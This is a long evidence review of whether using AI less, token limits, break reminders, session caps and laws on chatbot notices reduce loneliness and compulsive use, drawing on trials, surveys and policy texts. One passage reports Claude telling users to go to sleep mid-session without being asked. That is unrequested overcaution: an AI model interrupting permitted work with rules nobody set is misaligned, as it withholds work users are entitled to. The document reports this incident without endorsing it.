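*Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) left the direction of the effect open. Talking to AI might help people sort out their worries or encourage them to brood, and it might give them the confidence to see friends or take the place of friends. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in both cases. Because the predictions were made in advance, this is more persuasive than an explanation devised afterwards.

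The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so a result in this trial can be statistically significant and still be too small for most people to notice. They relied on participants to report how many days they had talked to AI, and never saw the conversations.

A bigger problem is that the trial combined AI use with daily reflection. According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, the assigned conversations could be about feelings, goals or worries. Thinking about one's worries for 28 days might make someone gloomier even without AI. A third group that kept a paper diary would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the effect of reflection.

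beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting with a random fellow student, or writing brief journal entries. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness fell among the students who texted each other but not among those who texted Sam. This suggests that the benefit of using AI less depends on what people do instead.

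Other trials found no clear harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. After 21 days, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and place in a community. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

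Only 155 people completed the trial, about 78 per group. A trial that small has a good chance of detecting effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would very likely miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial in the United Kingdom, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and compared them with 1,506 adults who talked to it once. The extra conversations did not discernibly improve mental or social health. This counts against the idea that people who use AI less will miss out on relief from loneliness, but it doesn't show that using less AI would help.

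The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). According to To Vima, the research included an experiment with about 1,100 people, some of whom talked every day for a week to a companion built for the study. Their loneliness fell by an average of 16 points on a scale of 1 to 100. That is a large drop in a short time, but over a month a companion could still make its user less likely to arrange dinner with a friend.

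### Why heavy use is weaker evidence

In a four-week trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People often cite the trial as proof that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, but participants chose how much they used the chatbot.

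The finding about heavy use is weaker evidence than a randomized result, even though it comes from a randomized trial. Participants were randomly assigned to type or talk to the chatbot, but they chose how long to use it. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial also can't show how they would have done without one.

An invented example shows how such a comparison can mislead. Suppose 100 lonely people and 100 others get a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. Lonely people have more empty evenings, so 40 of them become heavy users, compared with 10 of the others. Now 80% of the heavy users are lonely (40 of 50), but only 40% of the light users are (60 of 150). Heavy use seems to double the risk of loneliness, even though taking the chatbot away wouldn't make anyone less lonely.

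Surveys of people who already use companion apps have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI. One of the researchers, Diyi Yang, says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but a correlation can't establish that using AI made them lonelier.

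Following people over time helps somewhat. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. According to its title, sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. But only 37% answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this dropout statistically, but the correction can't account for something like a divorce during the year, which could have led a person both to rely on an AI companion and to feel worse.

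Assigning people to use AI also has a weakness, because they may respond differently to AI they didn't ask for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, only those who had preferred AI rated its support as better than a person's. The French trial may therefore overestimate the harm to people who talk to AI because they want to.

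In the same experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose it again, whatever they had originally preferred, so people may come to want AI use they didn't want at first. Shi and colleagues also report on a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, which is apparently the same trial as the one with voice and text. Over the month, people's preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when their conversations turned personal. That is a reason to take a growing habit seriously even if the average user isn't lonelier yet.

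### What people give up

Any benefit of using AI less has to be weighed against the help people lose. To estimate the value of that help, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users of generative AI in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that half of users would accept about $11. The average amount users would need was $124.50 because a minority placed a very high value on AI, and 12% refused even at $500.

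For about 115 million adult users, $124.50 a month comes to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion in July 2026 and attributes all of the growth since March to an increase in users. But nobody in the survey had to give up AI, and people may name a different price when the offer is real.

Zhao and colleagues paid $40 a week, or about $173 a month. Most American users would probably accept that amount, but those who would refuse may include both programmers who need a coding agent to meet deadlines and students who can't bear a night without an AI companion.

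People may demand a high price to give up AI even if it isn't good for them, just as a heavy smoker would want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't account for digital addiction or lost expertise. The British trial is a mild example of wanting something without enjoying it more. Some participants talked to an AI that the researchers had adjusted to be warm and personal. At first it was 11 points more engaging than a colder version on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

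At work, the drawbacks of using AI less are easier to see but hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to repeat its study of how AI affects programmers' speed, but more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Developers from the earlier study spent an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, though the plausible range is from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, since the developers who gain the most from AI are the least willing to go without it.

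Zhao and colleagues found that people worked about as many hours without AI as with it, and concluded that the extra socialising didn't interfere with work. This is only partly convincing, because they measured time but not output. An accountant who works eight hours a day either way may finish four reports with AI and three without it.

### Why abstinence is a poor guide to caps

None of these trials selected people who had lost control of their use. Zhao and colleagues studied people who could be paid to stop and who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, whereas problematic use is more closely linked to emotional motives. The French trial was open to people who had never used AI and offered them an instructional video. The average effects in these groups are weak evidence of how quitting would affect a student who keeps deleting and reinstalling a companion app. That student might sleep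 two more hours a night, which would matter far more than a small change in loneliness, but might also have a miserable week and then relapse.

The closest evidence comes from the follow-up to the deactivation experiment. Problematic use was lower than before the experiment in both the two-week and one-day groups, and the difference between them wasn't significant (−0.12 standard deviations). A before-and-after comparison of only the people who gave up AI for two weeks would have made their whole improvement look like a benefit of abstaining.

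Going without AI entirely is also very different from having a cap on use. If the benefit were proportional to the reduction in use, a cap that cut use by a quarter would lower loneliness by about 0.025 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 16 times as many people to detect that as to detect an effect of 0.10. But the benefit may not be proportional, because people who spent more time with AI each day didn't gain more from giving it up. People with older ChatGPT accounts did gain more.

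A cap could also restrict the wrong part of someone's use. If people become less lonely when they use AI less because they ask family and colleagues for help instead, a cap would need to reduce the small questions they send the AI throughout the day. A limit of 50 messages a day would leave most of those untouched, because it blocks only the messages after the fiftieth. For the student who starts chatting at midnight, the late messages are the harmful ones, but a daily limit that resets at midnight would give the student a full allowance at that hour.

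## Do token limits curb compulsive use?

Nobody seems to have tested whether token limits curb compulsive use. AI companies set them to ration scarce computing power and control costs. The evidence about how they affect people who struggle to stop comes from personal anecdotes. Some of these people are glad when a limit stops them, while others buy extra accounts or keep working late to use up an allowance.

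### What the limits are for

Anthropic says it may adjust its limits "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". In May 2026, it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code when it announced a deal for all the computing power of a SpaceX data center. A new supply of chips would not be a reason to double limits meant to protect users' sleep. Anthropic also offers break reminders and quiet hours, which users can dismiss, but its *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes these as separate from plan limits.

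OpenAI has similar reasons for its limits and has made them easier to get past. Cohen (2026) explains in *Beyond rate limits* that limits help OpenAI smooth demand and share access fairly, but that a hard stop frustrates people who are getting value from a product. OpenAI therefore built a system that switches users to paid credits as soon as their allowance runs out. Cohen calls the guiding principle "protecting user momentum". This helps a programmer with a 3 p.m. deadline, but it also makes it easier for someone who can't stop at 2:30 a.m. to keep going.

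### How the limits work now

The terms below come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*. Google's rules apply to adults and took effect in May 2026. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work is its assistant for longer tasks.

| | Short limit | Long limit | Ways to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, paid plans | Five hours | Weekly | Wait, upgrade or pay for credits |
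| Codex and ChatGPT Work, Plus plan | Five hours | Weekly | Wait, upgrade, pay for credits or use a reset |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work, Pro plans | None | Weekly | Wait, pay for credits or use a reset |
| Gemini apps | Five hours | Weekly | Wait or upgrade |

Claude's five-hour period starts with the user's first message. A programmer who starts at 8 p.m. and uses up the allowance by 10 gets a full one again at 1 a.m. The weekly limit resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account.

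People on more expensive plans often face fewer forced stops. Anthropic exempts verified accounts on Ultra, one of its higher plans, from the five-hour limit. In summer 2026, OpenAI lifted its five-hour limit for several weeks, then restored it for Plus but not for the more expensive Pro plan. Mendes reports in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that the company wanted to spread the load on its computers and had found that Plus users, many of them casual or new, were accidentally using up a whole week's allowance.

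bensadik thinks the people who burn out worst tend to be on unlimited plans. That could be because nothing stops them, or because the people who are already most absorbed buy the biggest plans.

Users can often pay to continue as soon as a limit stops them. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* describes a banner that may appear when the weekly allowance runs out, offering to restore it immediately for a fee. Some users can also turn on automatic reload, which buys more credits whenever their balance falls below a minimum they choose. They can set a monthly maximum, but until they reach it, they may pass their plan's limit without deciding to.

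### Tokens don't measure time

A language model generally has to process the earlier conversation again for each reply, so a long chat uses tokens faster and faster. Suppose a user has an allowance of 1,000,000 tokens, each turn (a message and its reply) adds 500, and every token counts equally. The first turn costs 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the third 1,500. After *n* turns, the total is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 250*n*(*n* + 1)

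The total reaches 976,500 tokens after 62 turns, and the 63rd would exceed the allowance. A user who starts a new chat every ten turns uses 27,500 tokens per chat, so the allowance covers 36 full chats and five more turns. A coding agent that reads 50,000 new tokens at each step and carries none forward stops after 20 steps.

The table assumes a turn every two minutes and an agent step every 30 seconds.

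| Use | Turns or steps | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One long chat | 62 | About 2 hours |
| A new chat every ten turns | 365 | About 12 hours |
| A coding agent | 20 | 10 minutes |

Caching changes these figures because the provider stores text the model has already processed and counts it for less when the model uses it again. Under the rates for Word, Excel and PowerPoint in OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, cached input uses a tenth as many credits as new input. At that rate, the long chat would last 190 turns, or more than six hours. The choice of model matters too, since input to GPT-6 Astra uses 50 times as many credits as the same amount of input to GPT-5.6 Luna.

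Caching can also make a token limit discourage breaks, because cached text expires and then counts in full again. Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* says this happens to a project's content with the first message after a long break. *How to hit your Claude weekly limit*, a programmer's parody of a how-to guide, puts the expiry time at one hour on the Max plan. If cached text counts at a tenth of its length, a message in an 800,000-token session uses about 80,000 tokens of the limit when sent within the hour and 800,000 when sent after a two-hour dinner.

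Token limits most affect people who work with long documents or code. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex*, a user complains that a single prompt used up a five-hour allowance without finishing the job. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says a long-running task can use far more of the allowance than a short request.

The student with the companion app might never reach such a limit. If the student sent a short message every two minutes from midnight to 5 a.m., and each turn added 100 tokens, the 150 turns would use 126,750 tokens, with cached text counted at a tenth of its length. That is about an eighth of the allowance. In 2025, Anthropic told customers on its $100-a-month plan that they could send at least 225 messages every five hours, or one every 80 seconds, if their conversations were fairly short. Few people could keep up that pace all night. A limit low enough to stop the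 student at 5 a.m. would also stop the coding agent after two steps.

### When a forced break helps

A usage limit can give people who use coding agents a stopping point that the work itself lacks. bensadik suggests that the cap on a cheaper plan can force users to take a break.

Pelykh gives the most detailed description of such a break in *I Spend $800/Month on AI Coding Tools and I Can't Stop*. Pelykh has four Claude accounts. When all four reach their usage limits, Pelykh spends about five minutes refreshing dashboards and working out which account will reset first. The anxiety peaks over the next ten minutes, as Pelykh thinks about someone else still producing code. It then fades, and after half an hour Pelykh can think clearly about whether the project is going in the right direction. Pelykh has never taken such a break voluntarily.

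Paid credits let people continue while the urge is strongest. This happened to Nic Lydon, who works in cybersecurity and published figures from billing records and an Apple Watch in *The Machine Zone*. The day after installing Claude Code, Lydon ran out of prepaid credit for the first time and bought $95.63 more 27 minutes later. Nine days later, the credit ran out again, and Lydon bought more after 78 seconds. If this is typical, a limit has to last at least half an hour to do any good.

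Lydon's watch detected no main sleep on five nights during the first eight days with Claude Code. Before then, Lydon had usually slept just under six hours a night. A watch can miss sleep, especially if its owner isn't wearing it, but these records are better evidence than a memory of sleeping badly. Prepaid credit differs from a plan limit, though running out of either interrupts the work. Lydon could too easily buy more credit and continue.

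Other people find something else to do when they reach a limit. In the Google forum thread *I'm the only one happy with the limits?*, one user had to wait an hour for a reset and spent half of it on a break. Another, who can't afford a higher plan, usually gets 90 to 120 minutes of work done and then does something else for a few hours. Neither describes any trouble stopping, so their accounts are weak evidence about compulsive use. They do suggest that limits most restrict people who can't pay to get past them.

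A few users depend on limits to stop at all. *Agentphasic sleep* quotes a developer, Dev Shah, who wrote about being able to sleep only after reaching the limits of Claude Code and Codex. The parody about the weekly limit similarly advises readers to waste tokens on purpose so that they have to go outside. Both are partly jokes, but it is reasonable for someone who can't stop on their own to want a limit that makes them.

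### When a limit becomes a schedule

A limit that stops a programmer at 10 p.m. might protect their sleep, but it might also disrupt it if they set an alarm for the reset at 1 a.m. Matt Wiese did something like this in 2025, according to ITC.ua's *The developer adapted his sleep to Claude's limits*. He worked for one to three hours until his allowance ran out, went to bed, and got up again after the five-hour reset. He was in his fourth week of this routine and said it had made him ten times as productive, though he didn't recommend it.

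Wiese's schedule sounds unhealthy, but he planned it, so it doesn't show that he had lost control. Some of this planning is just sensible budgeting. *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes users who had also planned their usage, so carefully that surprise free resets could leave them worse off. OpenAI responded by letting people save resets for later.

Unused allowances seem more likely to encourage compulsive use. On most plans, unused tokens expire at the reset, so stopping early can feel like wasting money. bensadik contrasts this with a gym membership, where people pay and then feel guilty for not going. In the podcast *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, Autoresearch and the Loopy Era of AI*, the AI researcher says he feels "nervous when I have subscription left over". He also remembers feeling nervous as a PhD student when expensive computer chips sat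 idle, so token limits didn't create this feeling, though they may have spread it to many more people.

Promotions can add to the pressure. *The Four-Hour Session Treadmill* (2026), by a University of Virginia writer who usually manages not to work in the evenings, describes starting one task after another at night to get as much as possible out of a Claude session. The writer says a promotion made this worse. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled the five-hour allowance for about two weeks, except from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern Time on weekdays, and the bonus usage didn't count toward the weekly limit. For Americans with daytime jobs, much of the extra allowance was available only when they would otherwise have been resting.

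The same limit could therefore raise some people's use and lower others'. Suppose two programmers each have a weekly allowance of 1,000,000 tokens. One needs only 600,000 but works an extra evening to avoid wasting the rest. The other would use 3,000,000 but has to stop at 1,000,000. The company would record a drop in total use, even though the limit led the first programmer to work an extra evening.

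The second programmer, Pelykh, can also get around the limit by buying more accounts. Pelykh uses up each account's allowance in 30 to 45 minutes, so four accounts provide two to three hours of use in each five-hour period. The extra accounts didn't get rid of the anxiety. Pelykh spends the start of the remaining two or more hours checking dashboards and wondering whether a fifth account would be excessive.

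bensadik also passes on two stories from other users. One drove 76 minutes at night to fetch a laptop because they couldn't stand being away from their credits. The other is the person with the 88 hours of missed sleep, which built up after their usage limit was doubled. If that second-hand story is even roughly true, it counts in favour of limits, because the trouble came when the limit was loosened.

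### What would settle the question

No published study seems to have used a change in token limits as a natural experiment on compulsive use. In a natural experiment, researchers compare people affected by a change with people who weren't, almost as if they had assigned the two groups themselves. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which compares capped AI plans with health insurance, notes that nobody appears to have modelled how users behave as they approach a cap or a reset. AI companies have data that could show this, for instance from August 2025, when Anthropic introduced weekly limits.

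The closest study is probably *Beyond Code* (2025), which used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to examine programmers' output. It shows how people may respond when they lose access, though it didn't measure compulsive use. Searches for "VPN", software that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT this way, comparing all Italians with people elsewhere would underestimate the effect of losing it. Studies of token limits would have the same problem if people opened extra accounts to get around the limits.

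OpenAI's decision to restore the five-hour limit for Plus but not for Pro would make a good natural experiment. If the share of Plus users active between 1 and 5 a.m. fell from 8% to 6% after the change, while the share of Pro users fell from 15% to 14%, the estimated effect of the limit would be a drop of one percentage point, which is the two-point drop among Plus users minus the one-point drop among Pro users. This assumes that late-night use would have changed equally in both groups without the limit, which researchers could check by comparing the groups' trends in the months before the change.

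Even a clear drop in late-night use wouldn't show that anyone slept more, because users who reach a limit on Codex can switch to Claude, as Karpathy recommends. Researchers would need to follow people across several companies' assistants and combine usage records with sleep-tracker data and questions about failed attempts to stop.

A randomized trial could also test which kind of limit works best. Researchers could recruit people who say they can't stop using a coding agent and give them all the same weekly allowance. Half would keep the usual five-hour resets and the option to buy more. The other half could not buy more, and if they used up their allowance in the evening, it would not reset until 7 a.m.

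## Do session caps and break reminders work?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of a session cap or a break reminder on an AI assistant. Simple reminders on social media and gambling sites have had very small effects, while limits people set for themselves have moderately reduced phone use. Government restrictions on young gamers achieved little, although the studies could have missed some benefits.

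A token limit can stop a coding agent within minutes but let someone send short messages all night. Time-based caps and reminders avoid this problem, but people can dismiss a reminder or switch to another assistant.

### From a summary to a ban

The measures below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Measure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage summary | Users see when and how they use the assistant | Claude's recap |
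| Dismissible reminder | A message suggests a break, and one click removes it | ChatGPT's break reminders |
| Self-set limit | Users choose when or how long they want to use it | Claude's quiet hours |
| Hard cap | The provider blocks further use after a set time | Character.AI's two-hour cap for minors |
| Ban | The provider or a government removes access | Character.AI's closure of open-ended chat to minors |

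Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a recap of up to 12 months of chats, with the user's main topics and the times they use Claude most. Users also see questions, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves, and can discuss their answers with Claude. At launch in July 2026, the recap didn't show total time. In The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*, Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, says the product team didn't want to maximise that number. But someone trying to cut down needs to know their total. Anthropic said it would add the figure later.

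Critics suspect that the recap is partly marketing. The Next Web cites TechCrunch's argument that a list of everything Claude has done for someone makes Claude feel indispensable. That could be true even if Anthropic means well. Anthropic could test this by showing the recap to randomly chosen users and checking whether they then chat more or less than other users.

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. Its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that appears during long sessions with a question about whether this is a good time for a break. The buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither mentions stopping. When the reminders came out, 9to5Mac was sceptical about their effect in *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* because there was no data. That was fair, as OpenAI had published none.

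Claude's reminders give users more choice but are no harder to ignore. Users choose how long they can use Claude in a day before a reminder appears, and they can then stop, snooze it or dismiss it. They can also set quiet hours for each day of the week, during which anyone who opens Claude sees a reminder and can click "Continue". If the student with the companion app could set similar quiet hours from midnight to 7 a.m., they could still get past the reminder with one click.

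Claude has also told people to rest, even without any such setting. AI Productivity's *Claude Is Sending Users to Bed Mid-Session* reports that users received this advice while coding, writing or doing research, and that Anthropic had no clear explanation. Users could apparently stop it by telling Claude to stay focused. The advice might annoy a nurse who works nights. Still, a companion someone is fond of might persuade them to sleep more effectively than a pop-up would. An experiment like the one with Jessie, the companion whose pleas delayed people's goodbyes, could test this.

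Character.AI went much further in October 2025, when it announced that it would close open-ended chat to users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap over the following weeks. This is the clearest example of a hard cap on a major AI companion, but it lasted less than a month. No published study seems to have followed these teenagers to find out whether they slept more, felt worse or moved to another app.

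### What the law requires

California, New York and China now require some AI services to display notices during long conversations. The sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the New York Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the Chinese rules.

| | Who gets the notice | When | What it must tell them |
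|---|---|---|---|
| California | Companion chatbot users whom the operator knows to be minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing use | That they are not communicating with a human |
| China | All users of services that offer ongoing emotional interaction | Every two hours of continuous use | To pay attention to how long they have been using the service |

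Only California's notice has to urge a break. New York's tells users what they are talking to, and China's draws attention to the time.

New York's notice is meant to weaken users' attachment to chatbots. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the state lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people start to treat an AI as human even when they know what it is, and that a reminder interrupts this. It may, but the student already knows that the companion is a program and still opens it at midnight, so a disclosure seems more useful for preventing deception than for helping people control their use.

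Earlier drafts of the rules in California and China were stricter. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version of the bill with three-hour notices for everyone, not just minors. That version would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, which the final law does not require. China's draft required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The final rules only require a reminder to watch the time.

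The Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, also require providers to remind users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction, through a pop-up or similar notice, that the content comes from an AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder under the same condition, but the full text applies it to every user. Providers must end the service promptly when someone asks to leave, and may not delay them by continuing the conversation. This appears to prohibit the guilt-tripping that some companion apps use when users say goodbye.

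China also bars providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Providers of other companion services must include a mode for minors with optional time limits, though the rules don't specify their length. Xinhua (2026) reports that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features shortly before the rules took effect. If people lost a companion this way, the rules may have affected them far more than a reminder would.

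None of these laws would help the student who chats from midnight to 2 a.m. much. The three-hour notices in California and New York would not appear during the session, and California's covers only minors. China's two-hour reminder would arrive just as the student was logging off. The programmer with the coding agent is unlikely to get a notice at all. China excludes work assistants from its rules, California excludes bots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, and JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes similar exclusions in New York.

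California has since gone beyond reminders. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that will impose time limits on minors' chatbot use, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

### The only figures from an AI company

In October 2026, OpenAI released the first data on whether its reminders work. Teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

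That sounds impressive, but every conversation ends eventually, and OpenAI's figure comes without a comparison group. Suppose the conversations that trigger a reminder would otherwise last another eight minutes on average, with the same chance of ending at every moment. The share that would end within five minutes anyway is

1 − *e*^(−5/8) ≈ 0.46

so the reminder might have had almost no effect. If the conversations would otherwise last another 30 minutes on average, only about 15% would end within five minutes, and the reminder would have roughly tripled that share. The published figure fits both cases.

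A pause of a few minutes is also a weak measure of success, because a teenager might take the break and then chat until 3 a.m. OpenAI could learn much more by withholding the reminder from a random half of long conversations and comparing how much both groups used ChatGPT over the rest of the night. This would take little extra work, since the company already records when people send messages.

According to the same report, teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight. A reminder every three hours would therefore reach very few of them. Those few may be the ones who need it most, but a teenager can lose a lot of sleep in much less than three hours. People may spend longer with companion apps, which these figures don't cover.

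### Reminders and friction on other screens

Gambling research tests pop-ups more directly. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied an online slot machine that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Of the sessions that reached that point, 0.67% ended immediately after a simple message, compared with 1.39% after a message that also told players how few people play for so long and corrected common mistaken beliefs about gambling.

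Better wording may have doubled the effect, but almost 99% of sessions still continued. The two messages ran at different times and weren't randomly assigned to players, so something else might explain the difference. Some players may also have stopped a few minutes later, which the study's strict measure would miss. OpenAI's five-minute window is much looser, so its "nearly half" isn't comparable with the 1.39%.

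TikTok's own tests found a similarly small effect. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use in a day. Their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, a drop of 1.4%.

Making an app slower to open seems to work better. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied an app that makes people wait and take a breath before a distracting app opens, then asks whether they still want to open it. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open distracting apps, and they made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. If they still gave up on 36% of attempts in the sixth week, they opened the apps about 40 times that week for every 100 attempts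 in the first (63 × 0.64).

These people had chosen to install the app, presumably because they wanted to cut down, and the field study had no comparison group. A second experiment therefore tested which part of the design mattered. Giving people the option to back out had the largest effect, and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging them to reflect did not.

If the same is true of AI assistants, ChatGPT's reminder has only the least useful of the three parts. It asks people to think about a break but doesn't make them wait, and neither button is labelled as a way to leave. Changing the buttons would be easy. A delay would probably work best before a chat begins, because people already chatting seem willing to wait, as most visitors to the French comparison site were.

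*Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, a randomized trial by Laura Zimmermann and Michael Sobolev (2023), assigned 112 people to turn their phone screens grey, commit to time limits, or only track their use. Grey screens reduced screen time immediately compared with tracking, while time limits reduced it less and more gradually. Neither grey screens nor time limits clearly improved well-being or academic performance in the short term.

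Because the third group also monitored their use, the trial can't show whether a usage summary such as Claude's is better than nothing. A grey screen would also do little to make a chatbot less attractive, since chatbots already display mostly black text on a plain background. The lack of a benefit for well-being is a more useful warning that a measure can reduce use without making people noticeably better off. But with so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small improvement.

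### Limits people set for themselves

The best evidence on self-set limits comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits for other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants couldn't raise it on the spot. Some could snooze a limit, in certain cases only after a wait, while others could not.

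Participants who had the option to set limits on their phone use, but weren't paid to do so, spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, web browsers and YouTube over 12 weeks, a drop of 16%. If people always used their phones exactly as much as they wanted, an optional limit should have made no difference. Allcott and colleagues therefore conclude that many people have self-control problems, and estimate from an economic model that these problems account for 31% of social media use. By that estimate, self-set limits removed roughly half of the excess use.

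This is much stronger evidence than the gambling and TikTok figures, because people were randomly assigned the option to set limits and the app measured their phone use directly. But the app didn't track laptops, so some people may have moved part of their use there. The experiment also ran in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home.

A 16% reduction would help some people but might not solve a serious problem. A student who chats from midnight to 2 a.m. would log off about 19 minutes earlier and still struggle to get up for class. But the 16% is an average that includes people who barely used the limits and people who cut down a lot. Someone who has deleted an app three times might be in either group.

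The experiment also tested whether a temporary reduction can last. For almost three weeks, another randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and they used the same apps 56 fewer minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used them 19 fewer minutes a day, apparently because their habits had changed. Even a short cap on AI use might therefore have lasting effects, although usage records showed no clear lasting drop among the ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks.

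Claude's quiet hours are much weaker than the limits in the experiment because users can dismiss them when they're tempted to keep going. An assistant could offer a stricter version in which people choose a closing time in the afternoon and can't change it until the next day. That would help a programmer who knows at 6 p.m. that they should stop at 11 but has changed their mind by 10:55.

### Government limits on young gamers

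In November 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined the effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. Their data covered about 7 billion hours of play from games built with Unity, a common set of tools for making games. They defined heavy gaming as at least four hours a day on at least six days a week.

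Heavy gaming did not fall after the rules began. An account was 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week than before, an increase the researchers had decided in advance to treat as too small to matter.

The result is hard to interpret because the data did not include players' ages. If minors had 20% of the heavily used accounts and the rules cut their heavy gaming in half, the total would fall by only 10%, and a small increase among adults could hide that drop. So the study shows that the rules did not greatly reduce heavy gaming in China overall, but they could still have helped a fair number of children.

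Children could also get around the rules by playing on an adult's account, and the data would then count their play as an adult's. In 2021 China tightened the limits to one hour an evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, China's largest games company, used facial recognition to catch children on adults' accounts. AI companies would face the same choice between limits that are easy to evade and intrusive checks on all users.

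From November 2011, South Korea's "shutdown law" barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. In *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, Changjun Lee, Hongbum Kim and Ahreum Hong (2017) estimated that the law increased sleep by about a minute and a half a night. In *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, Choi and colleagues (2018) concluded that it had no practical effect on internet use.

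The average gain of a minute and a half of sleep could reflect a much larger gain for a few teenagers, because most weren't gaming at 1 a.m. anyway. If only one in twenty were, and the law affected nobody else, that average would mean half an hour of extra sleep for each of them. We can't tell from the average whether this happened, but it does show that the law did little for the typical teenager's sleep, which matters because the law applied to everyone under 16.

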